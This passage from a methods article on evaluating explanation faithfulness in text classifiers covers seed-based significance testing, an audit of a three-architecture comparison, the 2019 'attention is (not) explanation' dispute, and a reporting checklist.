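t=\frac{d}{s\sqrt{2/n}}.
$$

| Seeds per classifier | *t* | 5% threshold | 95% confidence interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.98 | 2.31 | −0.008 to 0.108 |
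| 10 | 2.80 | 2.10 | 0.012 to 0.088 |

With five seeds the difference is not significant, but the interval includes differences twice as large as the one observed, so the result does not show that the classifiers are equally well explained. If the true difference were 0.05, a study would detect it about 41% of the time with five seeds, 75% with ten and just over 80% with twelve.

Testing three attribution methods gives the study three chances of a false positive. Dividing the 5% threshold by three raises the critical value for ten seeds from 2.10 to 2.64, which a *t* of 2.80 still exceeds. To compare two methods on the same ten models, the researcher should instead use a paired test, which uses the difference between the methods within each model, so the models' overall scores don't affect the result.

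Training one model of each type and using a thousand test texts as the sample takes less compute, but it can show only that those two trained models differ. Suppose scores vary between texts with a standard deviation of 0.20. If we treat the texts as independent, a difference of 0.05 between the models' mean scores gives a *t* of 5.6, which is strong evidence of a difference between those two models but not between the model types.

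With a standard deviation of 0.04 between seeds, 38% of pairs of models with the same architecture would differ by at least 0.05. In the test on texts, any difference above 0.018 is significant, so about three quarters of these pairs would differ significantly even though only the seed had changed. More texts make each model's score more precise but provide no information about other models.

Training each classifier with ten seeds still varies only the seed, which Bethard objects to. The search has already produced 40 models with varied hyperparameters, so the study can partly address this objection without more training. If BERT's explanations also score higher across those models, the result doesn't depend on the two winning configurations.

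### Auditing a comparison of three architectures

Atanasova and colleagues trained each architecture with five seeds and published standard deviations, so readers can test the differences. The table shows the faithfulness area for gradient-times-input explanations, combined using the L2 norm. Lower areas are better, and a positive *t* favours the convolutional network.

| Dataset | Convolutional | LSTM | BERT | *t* against LSTM | *t* against BERT |
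|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 31.6 | 38.0 | 37.1 | 4.09 | 3.38 |
| Film reviews | 49.2 | 36.0 | 50.2 | −4.69 | 0.21 |
| Tweets | 35.9 | 36.8 | 37.0 | 0.43 | 0.63 |

With five seeds, *t* has to exceed 2.31. The convolutional network's lead on e-SNLI is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but it had no clear lead on the tweets and did worse than the LSTM on film reviews. The paper's claim that this network was best for seven of nine methods also needs qualifying. In the full results, it was best for six methods on e-SNLI, four on the tweets and none on the film reviews, where the LSTM was best for all nine.

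The scale of the measure makes even the e-SNLI result hard to interpret. The reported areas appear to summarise each classifier's F1 score as more tokens are masked, so a less accurate classifier starts lower and tends to get a smaller area, which looks better. On e-SNLI, the convolutional network had the lowest F1 score. Dividing each area by the classifier's F1 score (as a percentage) removes almost all of the convolutional network's lead over BERT (0.411 against 0.415).

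A different correction leaves some of the difference. If we subtract 16.7, the F1 score of an untrained BERT, from both the area and the F1 score before dividing, the ratios are 0.25 and 0.28. The LSTM's lead on film reviews has the same problem, as its F1 score was only 0.567, against 0.773 and 0.856 for the other two models. Dividing by F1 brings the LSTM level with the convolutional network and puts it behind BERT. A random baseline for each architecture would help settle this, but the results include only one for each dataset.

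We cannot judge whether the unequal tuning mentioned earlier contributed. The listed ranges allow 11,520 combinations for the convolutional network and 23,040 for the LSTM, but only five learning rates for BERT, plus an unspecified search over the warm-up period. One convolutional run on e-SNLI took over three hours on average, so trying all 11,520 combinations would have taken more than four years on the single graphics processor used. The researchers must have tried only some of them, and the paper doesn't report how many.

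The ranking by accuracy also depends strongly on the search budget. In the search on e-SNLI, the average validation F1 was 0.756 for the convolutional network and 0.523 for BERT, although BERT's selected configuration reached 0.897. BERT's average and its standard deviation of 0.356 are what we would expect if about half of its runs had learned nothing. With a single random trial, the convolutional network would usually have been the safer choice.

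Tokenisation is another uncontrolled difference. The convolutional network and the LSTM started from GloVe word vectors, while BERT used subwords. Masking 10% of the tokens may therefore have removed different amounts of text. BERT was also the only model pretrained as a whole network, so the experiment cannot test the paper's suggestion that simpler architectures are easier to explain.

The conclusions about explanation methods are more secure because each model stays fixed. The L2 norm beat the mean on every dataset and architecture for both gradient multiplied by input and guided backpropagation, a variant that passes back only positive gradients. The norm and the mean gave almost the same results for the simple gradient, as they would if the software took absolute values before averaging. Bastings and colleagues later confirmed the advantage of norms on BERT with planted tokens.

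The paper's broader conclusion that gradient methods are the best choice is less well supported. Gradient times input, combined using the norm, had a lower area than LIME for all nine combinations of dataset and architecture, and the gap exceeded the 2.31 threshold in five. But in tests by Bastings and colleagues, the gradient norm did better than LIME on BERT and worse on the LSTM.

Zafar and colleagues contradict the conclusion more directly, finding that SHAP outperformed every gradient method in all 16 of their combinations of transformer and dataset. Atanasova and colleagues found that sampled Shapley values did worse than gradient norms on BERT. The two studies used different versions of the Shapley method, different replacements for missing tokens and different measures, so each ranking could be right for its own setup.

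The earlier study's figures also raise doubts about how it ran LIME and the Shapley method. For BERT, LIME reportedly used about four times as much computation as a simple gradient on e-SNLI, but 570 times as much on the tweets, which are of similar length. If these counts are right, LIME had far fewer altered copies to learn from on e-SNLI. The Shapley method's mean and standard deviation for BERT on e-SNLI (56.05 and 0.71) are identical to the random baseline's, possibly because of a copying error.

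### The dispute over attention

A 2019 dispute shows what a seed baseline can add. It concerns a bidirectional LSTM, which reads the text in both directions and produces a hidden state for each word. An attention layer weights each state, and the classifier predicts the label from the weighted average. Many researchers had presented these weights as explanations. Jain and Wallace (2019) argued in *Attention is not Explanation* that if the weights were explanations, they should agree with other measures of importance, and changing them should change the prediction.

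To test agreement, they calculated Kendall's rank correlation between attention and gradients. They also tried a simpler encoder, in which each hidden state depends on only one word. These are the average correlations for the positive class:

| Dataset | Bidirectional LSTM | Simple encoder |
|---|---|---|
| SST film-review sentences | 0.38 | 0.69 |
| IMDb film reviews | 0.37 | 0.66 |
| 20 Newsgroups (hockey or baseball) | 0.13 | 0.66 |
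| Diabetes in hospital records | 0.38 | 0.68 |

The encoders read the same words, so tokenisation cannot explain the gap. The published standard deviations measure variation between texts, so they don't show how much the results vary between seeds. But the simple encoder had the higher correlation on all 12 tasks, each with separately trained models, so chance differences between seeds are unlikely to explain the gap.

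The gap does follow partly from the way the researchers calculated the gradients. They held the attention weights fixed. If *h*ₛ is the hidden state at position *s*, αₛ its weight and θ the classifier's weights, the gradient for word *t* is proportional to

$$
\sum_s \alpha_s\,\theta\cdot\frac{\partial h_s}{\partial x_t}.
$$

In the simple encoder, word *t* affects only its own hidden state, so the sum has one term, which includes α*ₜ*. Attention and the gradient therefore share a factor and should correlate. In the LSTM, every word can affect every state. Jain and Wallace expected this contrast, and also found it when they deleted words one at a time instead of using gradients. The low correlation shows that attention and gradients disagree on the LSTM, but not which is wrong.

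For the other test, they kept the trained LSTM and replaced the attention weights for each text. In one negative review, the largest weight was on "waste". They found weights that emphasised "was" instead and left the predicted probability of a positive review at 0.01. They measured the change in attention with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical weights and 0.69 for weights on entirely different words. Changing a 90/10 split between two words to 10/90, for example, gives 0.37. On many texts, they found weights with a divergence close to the maximum that changed the prediction by no more than 0.01.

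Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the replacement test. A trained model computes its attention weights from the text, and Jain and Wallace had not shown that any trained model would produce the replacement weights. They also had no baseline for how much attention varies after ordinary retraining.

Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight models with different seeds as a baseline for how much attention varies without an adversary. On SST, attention changed little between seeds, so the large changes that Jain and Wallace found there are unusual. On the diabetes records, attention for negative cases varied widely between seeds, so similar changes there are less notable. Bethard cites this experiment as an example of a safe use of seeds.

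Wiegreffe and Pinter also tested whether the models needed attention by giving every word the same weight. The F1 score fell from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes records but only from 0.964 to 0.960 on AG News. On 20 Newsgroups it fell from 0.942 to 0.934, a difference of roughly three of the 334 test texts. They dropped both news datasets, since attention explains little if the model can do without it. Both the equal-weight and learned-attention models used hyperparameters that Jain and Wallace had chosen for learned attention. That makes the small drops on the news datasets stronger evidence that those models don't need attention, but settings unsuited to equal weights could account for part of the drop on the diabetes records.

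For a stricter version of the replacement test, they trained whole new models to imitate the original predictions while attending to different words. A setting λ controls how strongly the training rewards different attention:

| Dataset | λ | F1 | Average change in prediction | Divergence in attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 0 | 0.906 | 0.011 | 0.043 |
| IMDb | 0.001 | 0.905 | 0.022 | 0.615 |
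| Diabetes | 0 | 0.779 | 0.012 | 0.098 |
| Diabetes | 0.0002 | 0.775 | 0.015 | 0.409 |
| Diabetes | 0.001 | 0.690 | 0.051 | 0.646 |

On IMDb, a complete model could attend to almost entirely different words and classify just as well, so Jain and Wallace's main claim holds for that dataset even under the stricter test. On the diabetes records, a similar change in attention lowered F1 by nine points. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that attention is often easy to manipulate, but that the original test made this look easier than it is. They chose the training epoch for SST by the loss on the test set, so the exact trade-off there may look better than it would on new texts.

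Their last test gave the attention weights to a simple network that reads each word separately. On IMDb, this network reached an F1 score of 0.905 with the LSTM's weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with an adversary's. The LSTM's weights clearly identify useful words, but this is weak evidence of faithfulness because it doesn't show that the LSTM relied on those words. The adversary's weights also did as well as the LSTM's on another medical dataset, about types of anaemia.

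Later work has weakened claims on both sides. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) argues that an adversary trained to copy the original model's predictions, including its mistakes, will tend to use similar evidence. The stricter test may therefore underestimate how far attention can vary. A large divergence may also mean that the adversary has found another valid explanation, which the test cannot distinguish from a misleading one. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried the method on question answering and sentence-pair tasks. The method did not produce different attention there, so the IMDb result may not apply to those tasks.

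Removal tests address faithfulness more directly. According to *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022), Serrano and Smith (2019) had to remove many tokens before a classifier of Yelp or IMDb reviews changed its decision, which suggests that attention ranks words poorly. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) describes evidence that multiplying attention by its gradient predicts word importance better than attention alone. Both findings support caution about raw attention weights in recurrent classifiers. Neither these findings nor the original dispute can establish whether attention is faithful in a particular transformer.

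Wiegreffe and Pinter's study took about 250 training runs of 10 to 120 minutes each, nearly all on one graphics processor. By that standard, 60 or even 140 runs is reasonable for a comparison of explanations.

### A reporting checklist

Many of the doubts in these audits come from missing details that would have taken a few lines to report. A paper comparing explanations across classifiers should give:

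- The question, the measure of faithfulness and the smallest difference that matters, with a note of which choices the researchers made before seeing results.
- The hyperparameter ranges, number of trials, computation and selected settings for each classifier, including those with default settings.
- The number of retrained models, and the accuracy and explanation score of each one.
- The cleaning steps, maximum length and tokeniser for each classifier, with its fertility and splitting ratio on the study's own texts.
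- The library and version for each attribution method, along with its baseline or replacement token, number of steps or copies, explained output and rule for merging scores.
- The exact formula for faithfulness, whether higher or lower is better, which units the test removes and what replaces them.
- The random score for each model, and the lowest and highest possible scores where the researchers could calculate them.
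- The statistical test, with trained models rather than texts as the sample, a confidence interval and any correction for multiple comparisons.
- The score of every text on every model, so that others can repeat the analysis with different choices.
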